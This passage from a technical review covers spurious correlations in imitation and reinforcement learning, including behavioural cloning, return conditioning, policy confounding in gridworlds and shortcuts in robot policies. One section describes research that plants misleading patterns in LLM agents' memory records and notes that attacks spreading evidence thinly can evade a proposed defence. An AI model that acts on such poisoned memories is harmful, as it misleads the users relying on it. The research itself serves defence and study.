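| On-policy, asking the expert | H · (error late in the episode) |
| On-policy, matching the expert's rollouts | Error late in the episode |
| Off-policy cloning | Sum of the errors at every step |

Here H is an upper bound on how much the expert would lose in recovering from any single mistake. Early errors are unavoidable when the context is hidden, because the policy has to start with a guess. They drop out of the on-policy bounds if the policy improves later, but they stay in the off-policy bound permanently.

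The on-policy guarantee has three conditions. The observations must eventually reveal what matters about the context, whichever policy is acting. The learner must be able to recover from an early mistake with limited loss of performance. At least one of the policies the learner can choose must have an error that shrinks to zero as the history grows. If all three hold, training to within ε of a perfect match leaves an average gap of at most ε, or Hε if the method queries the expert.

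Swamy and colleagues construct a case in which cloning fails, since a looser bound alone does not prove that it does. At step t, the policy steps off a cliff with probability 1/(t + 1) and receives no reward afterwards. Its error at each step shrinks towards zero, yet the chance that it is still on the cliff after 999 steps is one in 1,000. This case has no hidden context. It shows that early mistakes can reduce a cloned policy's reward indefinitely, and the bandit shows how a hidden context can cause such mistakes.

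They also tested trained networks on two simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, the expert knew a target speed, and the learner observed only whether it was running faster or slower than the target. On Ant, the target speed was hidden for the first 200 steps. Cloning received 25 demonstrations, and one version also received the last five steps as input. Adding this history lowered cloning's reward on both tasks but did not sharply lower DAgger's.

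DAgger's advantage over cloning is partly due to extra data, because the expert also labelled 180 of the learner's own rollouts on HalfCheetah and 225 on Ant. Comparing cloning with and without a history avoids this problem, but it still doesn't distinguish self-delusion from simply copying smooth actions, since both make a policy repeat itself. The bandit is better evidence for self-delusion specifically.

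### When passive prediction is enough

Cloning causes no self-delusion if the policy observes everything that influenced the expert. Once θ is known, an action adds no information about it, so both update rules give the same result. Ortega and colleagues point out that rich observations often identify the task without an explicit label. For example, a camera image may show which of two jobs a robot has to do.

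Prediction can also be enough when the context is hidden at first but the observations soon reveal it. The evidence from the observations then outweighs the false evidence from the policy's actions, as in the two-context example when feedback is more than 90% accurate. An expert that varies its actions also helps, because each action is then weaker evidence about the context. Relying on either condition without testing is risky because the boundary in the bandit experiment is sharp.

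Some experts are impossible to imitate from the available observations. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who responds to car horns, while the imitator's data contain only video. It gives an algorithm that determines from a causal diagram whether imitation is possible. Swamy and colleagues avoid the hardest cases by keeping the hidden context fixed throughout an episode. If the context kept changing and left only a momentary trace, a longer history would not help the policy infer it.

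### Mistaking luck for a good decision

The Decision Transformer can make a related mistake about the return it receives as an input. In training, this is the return that the recorded episode later earned. In use, a user enters a high target instead, and the model produces the actions that tended to accompany such returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as close to conditional behavioural cloning, because the model never estimates the value of an action.

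Ortega and colleagues identify the error as another form of self-delusion. In a recording, a high return is evidence that circumstances were favourable. The model's prediction depends in the same way on a target return that a user types in, even though that target gives no information about the circumstances.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a choice between one safe action and two gambles. The safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. In the recordings, each action was chosen a third of the time. For a model conditioned on a return of 1,

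P(a | return = 1) ∝ P(a) · P(return = 1 | a).

The other gamble never returns exactly 1, so it has zero weight. The safe action has weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and the remaining gamble has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, whereas always choosing the safe action would return 1. More data would only make the model's estimate of these proportions more precise.

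The result also depends on the policy that collected the data. If the recordings contained only these two actions and the gamble made up 90% of them, then by the same formula the model would gamble 82% of the time and lose 1.86 on average, a small improvement on the recorded average of −2.15. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows more generally that conditioning on success cautiously improves the policy that collected the data, provided that success is aligned with the real objective. The main risk in that case is that the policy changes too little. Conditioning on very high returns is more dangerous, because sometimes only a lucky gamble can produce them.

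Paster and colleagues prove that a target is reliably achievable if and only if, among the recorded episodes that reached it, the environment behaved as it usually does after the same history of states and actions. The gamble violates this condition because it always succeeded in the episodes that returned 1. Deterministic environments always satisfy the condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists a broader set of conditions for this kind of training to find the best policy: the environment must be nearly deterministic, the data must cover expert behaviour, and each return must correspond to a unique best action.

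### Replacing the return with an average

The repair that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, conditions the policy on an average return instead of the return of a single episode. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Training rewards groupings that help to predict the actions and penalises those that help to predict how the environment will respond, so that the groups reflect behaviour and not luck.
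2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

In the gambling example, each group would ideally correspond to one of the three actions. The winning and losing gambles would then share an average of −2.5, and a target of 1 would select only the safe action.

ESPER earned the full 1.0 on this task, while the Decision Transformer scored −0.02. On a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its result there. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, ESPER scored 0.99. The Decision Transformer's score in that test is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.8 in a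 table and no more than 0.2 in the text.

Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action, also earned 1.0 on the gambling task and scored 0.70 on 2048, so ESPER is not the only method that averages over luck. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Its results vary because the same recordings can be grouped in many ways. Its guarantee requires a policy with memory and groups that carry no information about luck given the entire history, but the practical version enforces the condition on groups only for the most recent state.

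Common benchmarks rarely reveal the luck problem, because Atari games and simulated walking robots are deterministic or nearly so. They also give little reason to prefer return conditioning. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tested a simpler method that keeps only the best episodes and clones them. With rewards moved to the end of each episode, this method beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine walking datasets and averaged 78.2 points against 75.4. But it would not solve the gambling problem, because cloning only the episodes that returned 1 produces the same policy as before, which gambles a third of the time.

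### Language-model agents and their own records

A language model's output also becomes part of its later input. Ortega and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a restaurant chatbot that claims cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu has tacos, but it returns to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They argue that the correct prediction after a word the model generated, P(next | do(word)), differs from the correct prediction after an informed person writes the same word. They expect the difference to be small if the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

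Agents with long-term memory can carry such errors beyond a single conversation because they store records of past interactions and retrieve some of them when they face a new decision. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests how misleading patterns in these records affect agents, using tasks from ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments), LoCoMo (long conversations) and WebShop (online shopping).

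For each collection, the researchers built a graph of causes and effects and searched for pairs of variables that were correlated without one causing the other. They checked the pairs with statistical tests and by editing the episodes, which left 21,972 pairs of three types:

- **Explicit confounding.** A recorded common cause produces the correlation. In ALFWorld, agents that visited the fridge first tended to succeed, because many of them had the task of cooling something. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.03 once the researchers accounted for the type of task.
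- **Unmeasured confounding.** The common cause is missing from the records. Well-tuned agents both explored in a spiral and succeeded more often, which made spiral exploration appear useful.
- **Collider bias.** Selection creates the correlation. Efficient work and a convenient starting position both shorten an episode, so a memory that favours short episodes makes the position appear to matter for success.

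Unmeasured confounding has the same structure as Ortega and colleagues' boxes, where something hidden influences both the action and its result. Collider bias is closer to the luck problem, because both involve learning from episodes selected by a consequence.

The researchers planted these patterns in the memory records without changing the tasks, then asked questions that a misled agent would get wrong. They tested four memory systems with three language models. A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve records by similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph link them in a graph.

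Memory improved ordinary performance but also made agents follow the planted patterns. With Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld, accuracy on the original tasks rose from 51.9% without memory to between 63.7% and 86.2% with it. The rate of reasoning from unmeasured confounding rose from 7.3% to between 61.8% and 77.4%. Part of this increase follows from the design, since an agent without memory never receives the planted records. The numbers measure how readily agents accept misleading records, not how often such records arise in normal use.

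According to the second finding, unmeasured confounding was the main weakness on every task collection except LoCoMo. The Llama 4 results clearly support this. With AriGraph on WebShop, for example, the rate for unmeasured confounding was 81.7%, compared with 48.3% for explicit confounding and 42.6% for collider bias. With Qwen, however, unmeasured confounding was the worst type in only 8 of 16 combinations of memory system and task collection. Graph memories also had a weakness on LoCoMo, where repeated co-occurrence strengthened misleading links. With Llama 4, their rates for explicit confounding on LoCoMo were 67.8% and 72.4%, compared with 58.9% and 63.4% for the other two systems.

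The third finding is that after an agent retrieved a misleading record, its later decisions were also less accurate. Accuracy sometimes partly recovered, and the pattern varied with the memory system and the task. These later errors matter because the agent's next actions produce new records, which it may later retrieve as support for the same mistake.

*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a correction, CAMEL, which takes the numerical vector representing each stored record and subtracts the average vector of the records written in the same step, to remove the effect of their shared circumstances. At retrieval, it prioritizes records whose relevance depends least on such circumstances. For G-Memory with Llama 4 on ALFWorld, CAMEL reduced the unmeasured-confounding rate from 57.6% to 38.3% and raised ordinary accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%. It was less effective when an attacker spread misleading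 evidence thinly over many steps or imitated a genuine causal chain in a graph memory.

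## Correlations that a reinforcement learner creates by its own behaviour

Early in training, a reinforcement learner tries many actions and reaches the same places by different routes. As its policy improves, it repeats a few successful routes, and observations that used to vary independently start to occur together. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) called this effect policy confounding. The agent's own policy creates spurious correlations among its observations, and the network may learn to rely on them. This can happen without a demonstrator or any flaw in how people collected the data.

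### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example in *Bad Habits* is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with a start on the left and two goals on the right, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal of that colour, and loses 1 for reaching the other and 0.1 for each step. The agent observes its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so its input also includes a stack of past observations.

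While the agent is still wandering, it can reach any cell after either signal, so it has to remember which one it saw. Once it has learned the task, it takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so the remembered signal is redundant in the agent's own data, and a network that ignores it loses no reward. This redundancy requires that the two paths do not overlap, because location would not reveal the signal in a shared cell.

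Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. They then evaluated the agents in a version with ice in the middle, which makes them slip from one path to the other. An agent that saw green but slipped to the lower path will walk to the purple goal if it goes by its location alone. Averaged over 10 runs, the agents' return was lower with the ice than without it.

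The ice only pushes the agent onto routes it could have taken in the training maze by choosing to move up or down. Out-of-trajectory generalisation means acting well on such routes, which are possible in the training environment but not part of the agent's usual policy. Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies, and normally enters the printer room only to make copies. When the direct corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. A wet floor or a request for a glass of water would be a different kind of test, because the robot has never encountered either.

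### What a policy needs to remember

Let s stand for everything the agent could use, which in the T-Maze is its whole history. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and discards the rest. It is Markov if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward and the next representation, for every state s and action a:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

A Markov representation is minimal if discarding any of its variables would violate one of these equations. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation is Φ*(s) = (x₀, l), the initial signal and the current location, so an agent that knows both can ignore the rest of its history.

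A π-Markov representation has to satisfy the equations only for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there, so it can contain much less information. For a policy that never moves, the empty representation is enough because nothing ever changes. For the best policy in the T-Maze, the location l is enough from the second step onwards.

The two standards differ because of what the policy does, and an intervention makes the difference visible. In *Bad Habits*, a representation Φ is confounded by a policy π if, for some state and action,

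R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the corresponding inequality holds for the next representation. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, do(Φ(s)) sets the kept variables to given values and considers every state that shares them, visited or not. In the T-Maze, an agent that follows the best policy and stands at the green goal always receives +1. If somebody places the agent there, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

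Suau and colleagues then prove that a π-Markov representation is always confounded if it uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. If it were not confounded, its predictions would hold for every state with the same values of those variables, including states the policy never visits, so the representation would be fully Markov. This is impossible because, by definition, no representation smaller than a minimal one is Markov.

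The theorem establishes only that such a representation may be available without loss of reward, not that training will find it. Suau and colleagues note that simple habits can be an advantage when memory, computing power or data are limited, and relying on such a representation does no harm as long as the agent stays on its usual routes.

Spencer and colleagues' objection to the causal account of copying also applies here. The signal is an observed variable, and a learner whose data covered both signals at every location would have to use it. The remedies below work largely by restoring that coverage. Unlike in the copying case, the agent had this coverage early in training and lost it because its policy improved.

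### Keys, diversions and a fading signal

Key2Door is a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the far end. The agent sees its location but not whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key and has picked it up by the time it approaches the door. It can therefore learn to choose actions based on location alone. In the evaluation it starts near the door without the key.

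Both tasks so far require memory, but policy confounding can also occur when the agent observes everything it needs. In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of seven columns and two rows, and eight bits give its exact position. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the bit that indicates the row. In the evaluation, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row, where that bit matters.

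Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN (deep Q-network) agents on the three tasks, with 10 random seeds each. PPO learns only from episodes that its current policy has just produced. DQN, which Mnih and colleagues developed for Atari, learns from a replay buffer of past experience, which includes episodes from older policies. PPO's return in the altered environments first rose along with its return in training, then fell once the agent had committed to a route. DQN still performed optimally in both the training and altered environments long after it had found the best policy.

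A further check showed that the PPO agents had stopped using the signal in the T-Maze. The researchers took the agent's stack of observations, switched the signal from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right cell, near the goals. That effect then faded and was gone by 100,000 steps, while the signal's influence at the starting cell kept growing. The agent had learned the correct rule and then lost it, so stopping earlier would have given a better policy, but no one could have told from the training return when to stop.

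### Replay and random actions

If the problem comes from a narrow range of recent episodes, keeping older ones should help. DQN's replay buffer held 100,000 experiences in the main experiments. When Suau and colleagues reduced it to 10,000, performance in the icy maze fell after the initial exploration. The agents stopped exploring randomly after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer had discarded every experience from that period. The large buffer would still hold some until step 120,000. If training goes on long enough, a large buffer may therefore only postpone the problem.

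Continued exploration also helped. In the main experiments, the proportion of random actions fell from 1 to 0. When it fell only to 0.1, DQN coped with the ice even with the small buffer. PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined when the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time. Noise also helped in Diversion, but it was not enough in Key2Door. Too much noise changes which policy is best, since an agent that sometimes moves at random should keep further from a cliff than one that never does.

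These three gridworlds show that agents trained with standard methods can learn a correct rule and then replace it with a habit. Suau and colleagues designed the tasks to reveal this failure, with few variables and clearly separate routes, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings.

### Why subtracting an average can help

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s. More often it is the advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the average value over the actions the policy might take. Subtracting V makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average. Suau (2025) argued in *Breaking Habits* that subtracting V also counteracts policy confounding.

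Suppose the network keeps only Φ(s). It then gives the same V to every state that shares Φ(s), and this V is an average over all the state-action pairs that occur there. Write p for P(s, a | Φ(s)), the share of one particular pair, and Q̃ for the average value of the other pairs, weighted by how often they occur. Then

V(Φ(s)) = p·Q(s, a) + (1 − p)·Q̃,

and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

A = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

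The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage. Suppose an agent at the end of the upper path in the T-Maze heads for the green goal whatever the signal was. On 95% of its visits the signal was green, and the action is worth +1. On the other 5% the signal was purple, and the same action is worth −1. The average value is V = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −1.9. Multiplying the size of each advantage by how often its case occurs gives both cases the same weight, 0.095. With raw values, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05, so the green case would outweigh the purple case 19 to 1.

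Subtracting V leaves the exact gradient unchanged, so it helps only because training estimates that gradient from small samples. In a batch with 32 visits to this cell, the chance of seeing no purple case is 0.95³², or about 19%. Each visit in such a batch reinforces the habit with a weight of 1 under raw values but only 0.1 under advantages, so using advantages strengthens the habit much less before a counterexample appears.

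Suau calculated the same effect for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can observe whether it has the key. The table gives the figures for an agent that uses only its location and is in the last cell before the door. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key in this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
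|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Moving right without the key scores 0, so an agent trained on raw values gets no update from this mistake. Training on advantages instead produces a large correction, which grows as the mistake becomes rarer.

The second column also suggests why noise failed in Key2Door. There are two possible actions, so replacing 20% of a good agent's choices with random ones still leaves it taking the best action 90% of the time. At that rate it almost never reaches the door without the key.

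### Results with and without the advantage

In the three gridworlds, PPO agents trained on raw values did badly in the altered versions, while those trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered ones. Results were similar with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. In the T-Maze, the raw-value agents ended up using the signal only at the start, while the advantage agents used it throughout.

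The earlier PPO agents had also used advantages, but they failed. Suau suggests that the cause was normalisation, a default step in most PPO software that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. When he trained PPO with normalisation, it again performed poorly in the altered Key2Door. Rescaling preserves the ratios between deviations from the batch average, but it undoes the overall shrinkage that happens when nearly all the steps in a batch are familiar, so small differences between routine steps again cause large updates.

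Larger batches helped the raw-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze. The improvement in the first two tasks is consistent with small batches lacking counterexamples.

The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from reweighting. In the T-Maze, the raw-value agents settled on one path for each signal, while the advantage agents kept using several equally good paths. An agent that varies its route keeps visiting cells where its location does not reveal the signal, and that alone would preserve the correct rule. Reweighting may have caused the variety, but separating its direct effect from the effect of varied routes would require holding the routes fixed.

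The derivation also assumes that Q reflects the full state, which is reasonable when the algorithm estimates Q at least partly from whole-episode returns. The formula no longer holds in this form if the network that estimates Q also ignores the key. Suau makes no claim about larger environments and does not guarantee that the learned representation will be causal.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

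Researchers had reported related failures in larger environments before anyone described policy confounding. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, a given sequence of actions almost always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It records every history it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. To make memorisation fail, they introduced sticky actions. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. The table shows average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training.

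| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. Each agent was trained and scored under the same conditions, so the table shows that DQN can learn a policy that tolerates sticky actions when it trains with them. It does not show how a DQN agent trained on the deterministic games would perform if sticky actions were then introduced, so it does not rule out memorisation by DQN. Machado and colleagues also reproduce an earlier comparison that tests this kind of change, using agents trained by an evolutionary method. Agents trained without randomness did significantly worse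 under several mild forms of it than agents trained with some.

Varying only the start of the game is a weaker remedy. Researchers had tried beginning with a random number of idle steps or at a point taken from a human's game, but the game is still deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the episode, and they are on by default in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for Atari research. In the Dopamine experiments, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger variant called Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

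Sticky actions also make the previous action relevant to policies that receive a history, because what the game does next depends on that action. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes the games less fully observable. Sticky actions, a remedy for memorised sequences, therefore give the policy a legitimate reason to use its own last action, the input that misled the cloned drivers.

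### Timers and scoreboards

A confounded policy may also use a variable that no minimal representation contains. Suppose an agent always starts in the same place and follows the same route. The time then determines its position, so the agent can choose every action using only a clock. The clock would be useless if the agent's route varied.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a case of this in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents earn reward by moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner and background objects such as clouds. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

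When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains were moderate. The scoreboard-only result shows that the shortcut is sufficient for training, and the gains from hiding the scoreboard suggest that ordinary agents rely on it to some extent.

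Observational overfitting refers to an agent's reliance on features of its observations that have nothing to do with how the environment works. It only partly overlaps with policy confounding. The timer tracks Sonic's position only because the agent plays each level in much the same way, but the clouds move backwards whenever Sonic moves forwards, whatever the policy, so the game creates that correlation. The test levels were also new, so the experiment did not measure out-of-trajectory generalisation in the strict sense.

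Song and colleagues built a linear control task to study the problem without these complications. The agent received two copies of the state, one with the same form in every level and a much larger one with a form specific to each level. With a single training level, the two copies are interchangeable, like the target and the lamp in the opening example. They proved for a simplified version that gradient descent does not remove the weight on the level-specific copy. In the experiments, the drop in performance on new levels grew roughly with the square root of that copy's size. Adding more linear layers made the drop smaller, even though it did not change which policies the network could represent.

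### Taking over another agent's episode

A more direct way to put an agent on an unfamiliar trajectory is to let a different agent begin the episode. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, did this with four simulated robots and 160 trained agents. They took states from the middle of one agent's most successful runs, handed control to another agent, and counted a failure if the simulator ended the episode, for example because the robot fell. The two agents had trained with the same method and differed only in their random seeds. The table gives the percentage of failures for PPO and for SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a method that rewards variety in the agent's actions.

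| Robot | PPO, original agent continues | PPO, another agent takes over | SAC, original agent continues | SAC, another agent takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The original agents could nearly always continue from these states, so failure was not inevitable. Each Humanoid agent balanced with its own upper-body posture, so an agent taking over from another had to shift from that agent's posture to its own without falling. Failure rates stayed low for the four-legged Ant, which is hard to tip over.

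Suau and colleagues interpret these results as a simple form of policy confounding, in which an agent memorises what to do in its own postures and may rely on irrelevant details of them. But the states visited by different Humanoid agents hardly overlapped, so a network could also fail simply because it had never trained on anything similar. Unlike the signal-switching test in the T-Maze, Lan and colleagues' experiment did not examine which variables the agents ignored. It is therefore weaker evidence about the cause of poor out-of-trajectory generalisation than it is about the failure itself, for which the evidence is strong.

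Their remedy is to start some training episodes from states that the agent itself visited earlier in training. From five promising candidates, the method picks the state to which the agent currently assigns the lowest value, because low values tended to go with failure. When a SAC agent on Humanoid took over from another SAC agent, this reduced its failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8%, with the same number of training steps and no loss in ordinary performance. Starting from the states of 16 other trained agents gave a failure rate of 13.2% and required training those agents first. With only one other agent, the failure rate rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's runs.

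### Tests since 2025

Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, found a behaviour similar to the T-Maze habit. Their agents had to see a cue, travel some distance and make a choice that depended on the cue. One transformer policy could look back only three or five steps, too few to reach the cue, yet it solved the task. In some cases it waited for a time that depended on the cue, so its arrival time encoded the cue. In others it turned to the right and back every two steps, depending on the cue, so its recent observations indicated the correct choice.

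This behaviour substitutes for a memory that the network lacks. In the T-Maze the agent ignored a signal that was still in its input, whereas here the correlation between cue and movement is the only record of the cue. This correlation should be just as fragile, because anything that delayed the agent or turned it around could erase or falsify the record. Strauss and colleagues mention the behaviour briefly, based on three runs of a comparison agent, and did not test its fragility by disturbing it.

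A drone's pilot or collision-avoidance system may take control for a few seconds and then hand it back. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated such interruptions for recurrent policies that steer through traffic with incomplete information. During an override, the network's memory keeps updating on observations from manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. Interruptions made facts about the task harder to recover from that memory and raised the risk of collision after control returned to the policy. The changed memory led to different actions, which in turn changed the flight path and later memory updates.

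The best of three modified networks, which received information about the interruption, reduced later collisions by 74% and mission failures due to interruptions by 69%, without performing worse in uninterrupted flights. The simulation was simple, with one drone flying at constant speed in a horizontal plane. Conrad and colleagues show that recurrent policies can suffer when something else chooses their path, but they did not test whether the policies ignored a variable that was redundant in their usual flights.

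Memory can prolong a disturbance even without an override. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) added noise to a single frame of a recorded episode and, separately, shuffled the first few frames. Both changes affected the agents' later behaviour, and in recurrent networks the effect could persist far into the episode. The shuffling test points to memory in particular, because the agent had seen every image before. But a shuffled history may be one that no agent could produce, so this test is harsher than the ice in the T-Maze.

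Some shortcuts in reinforcement learning come from correlations already in the training data, not from the agent's own behaviour. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They added an irrelevant label, made to look like a web-index entry, to all the factual questions, so the label was correlated with the type of question regardless of what the agent did. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the trained agents searched the web 40.1% of the time when the label was present and 0.9% of the time when it was not.

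As in the gridworlds, the shortcut appeared once the agent had become good at the task. Labels that suggested programming caused little unnecessary use of code on the mathematics problems, and the agents had barely improved at mathematics during training. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes such shortcuts possible. The wording of the label also mattered. Programming labels on the factual questions, which the agents did learn to answer, raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

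## When several inputs carry the same information at once

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each irrelevant label arrived together with its question, so the labels did not depend on history. A typical robot policy also receives several inputs at once: camera images, a written instruction and proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joints, gripper and pose). If the demonstrations are narrow enough, one of these inputs can predict the next action almost as well as all of them together.

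### Joint sensors and cameras

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. The table was 80 cm high in every demonstration. The policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but failed in all 30 at 72 cm and all 30 at 90 cm. It predicted movements relative to the gripper's current position, so the movements it had learned would have worked at any of these heights.

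The researchers then shifted the height reading to compensate for the new table and left the images unchanged. The policy succeeded in every trial at both heights, which shows that the absolute height reading had caused the failures. A policy trained without proprioception succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm but only 17 at 90 cm. Wider wrist cameras raised the 90 cm result to 29, so removing proprioception works well only if the cameras show everything the task requires. A robot's starting pose might mislead a policy in a similar way, and *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the possibility that the pose acts as a shortcut for selecting a mode of action.

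The harm also appears when the table stays in place. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared policies that received only images with policies that also received the gripper's pose and opening. The objects started in a different place in each test, while the gripper always started in the same place. The policies with the extra input performed 15.8% worse. In the main comparison, across eight simulated tasks, average success was 72.6% with images alone and 62.8% with both inputs.

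To find out when the extra input did harm, Lu and colleagues ran the image-only policy on an assembly task and switched to the policy with the extra input for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving forward, but it noticeably lowered success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together. At those points the motion changes, and the right change depends on the object's position, which the gripper's readings do not show.

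### Why the easier input wins

The policy in this study had a separate encoder for each input and added their contributions in the first layer of a shared output network. With f_s for the proprioceptive features and f_v for the visual features, the predicted action was

â = (ψ_s(f_s) + ψ_v(f_v)) · W + b.

Each encoder's gradient contains the same factor, the remaining error â − a. Proprioception reduces this error quickly because its signal is compact. When the gripper closes, one number goes from 1 to 0, while only a few pixels change in the image. As the error shrinks, so does the gradient that reaches the visual encoder.

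Suppose the correct output is 1, and the policy's output is the sum of a contribution from proprioception and one from vision. Both start at 0 and grow in proportion to the remaining error. If the proprioceptive contribution grows nine times as fast as the visual one, training ends with 0.9 from proprioception and 0.1 from vision. The visual contribution stops growing because no error remains, even though the images alone could have supplied the whole answer.

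This example assumes that the inputs are fully redundant. In the robot tasks, a policy cannot predict where a new object will be from proprioception, so some error remains and the visual encoder should still learn something. Lu and colleagues froze the visual encoder after joint training and trained a new output network on its features alone. Success on the assembly task was 61%, compared with 83% for a policy trained on images from the start, which supports the weaker claim that the encoder learns less when proprioception is available. The policies also received five steps of history, so they could infer the arm's recent motion from the gripper readings, and some of the harm may have come from copying that motion.

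The proposed remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), slows down the proprioceptive encoder. It first divides each demonstration into stretches of consistent motion. A small recurrent network then estimates ρ, the probability that a step belongs to a transition between stretches. The proprioceptive weights ω_s are updated by

ω_s ← ω_s − λ · (1 − ρ) · η · ∇L(ω_s),

where η is the learning rate, L is the behavioural-cloning loss and λ is a constant, usually 0.3. At ρ = 0.8, the proprioceptive encoder takes steps 0.06 times the normal size. In the example above, its ninefold advantage would become 0.54, and vision would supply about 65% of the answer instead of 10%.

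| Training | Average success on eight simulated tasks (%) | Successes in 120 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6 | 76 |
| Both inputs | 62.8 | 52 |
| Both inputs, proprioception hidden at random | 73.3 | 70 |
| Both inputs, GAP | 80.7 | 99 |

The policy did better with both inputs and GAP than with images alone, so proprioception was useful once it no longer held back visual learning. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Octo, a generalist robot model. Its average success on four tasks was 83% with images only, 73% with both inputs and 90% with both inputs and GAP.

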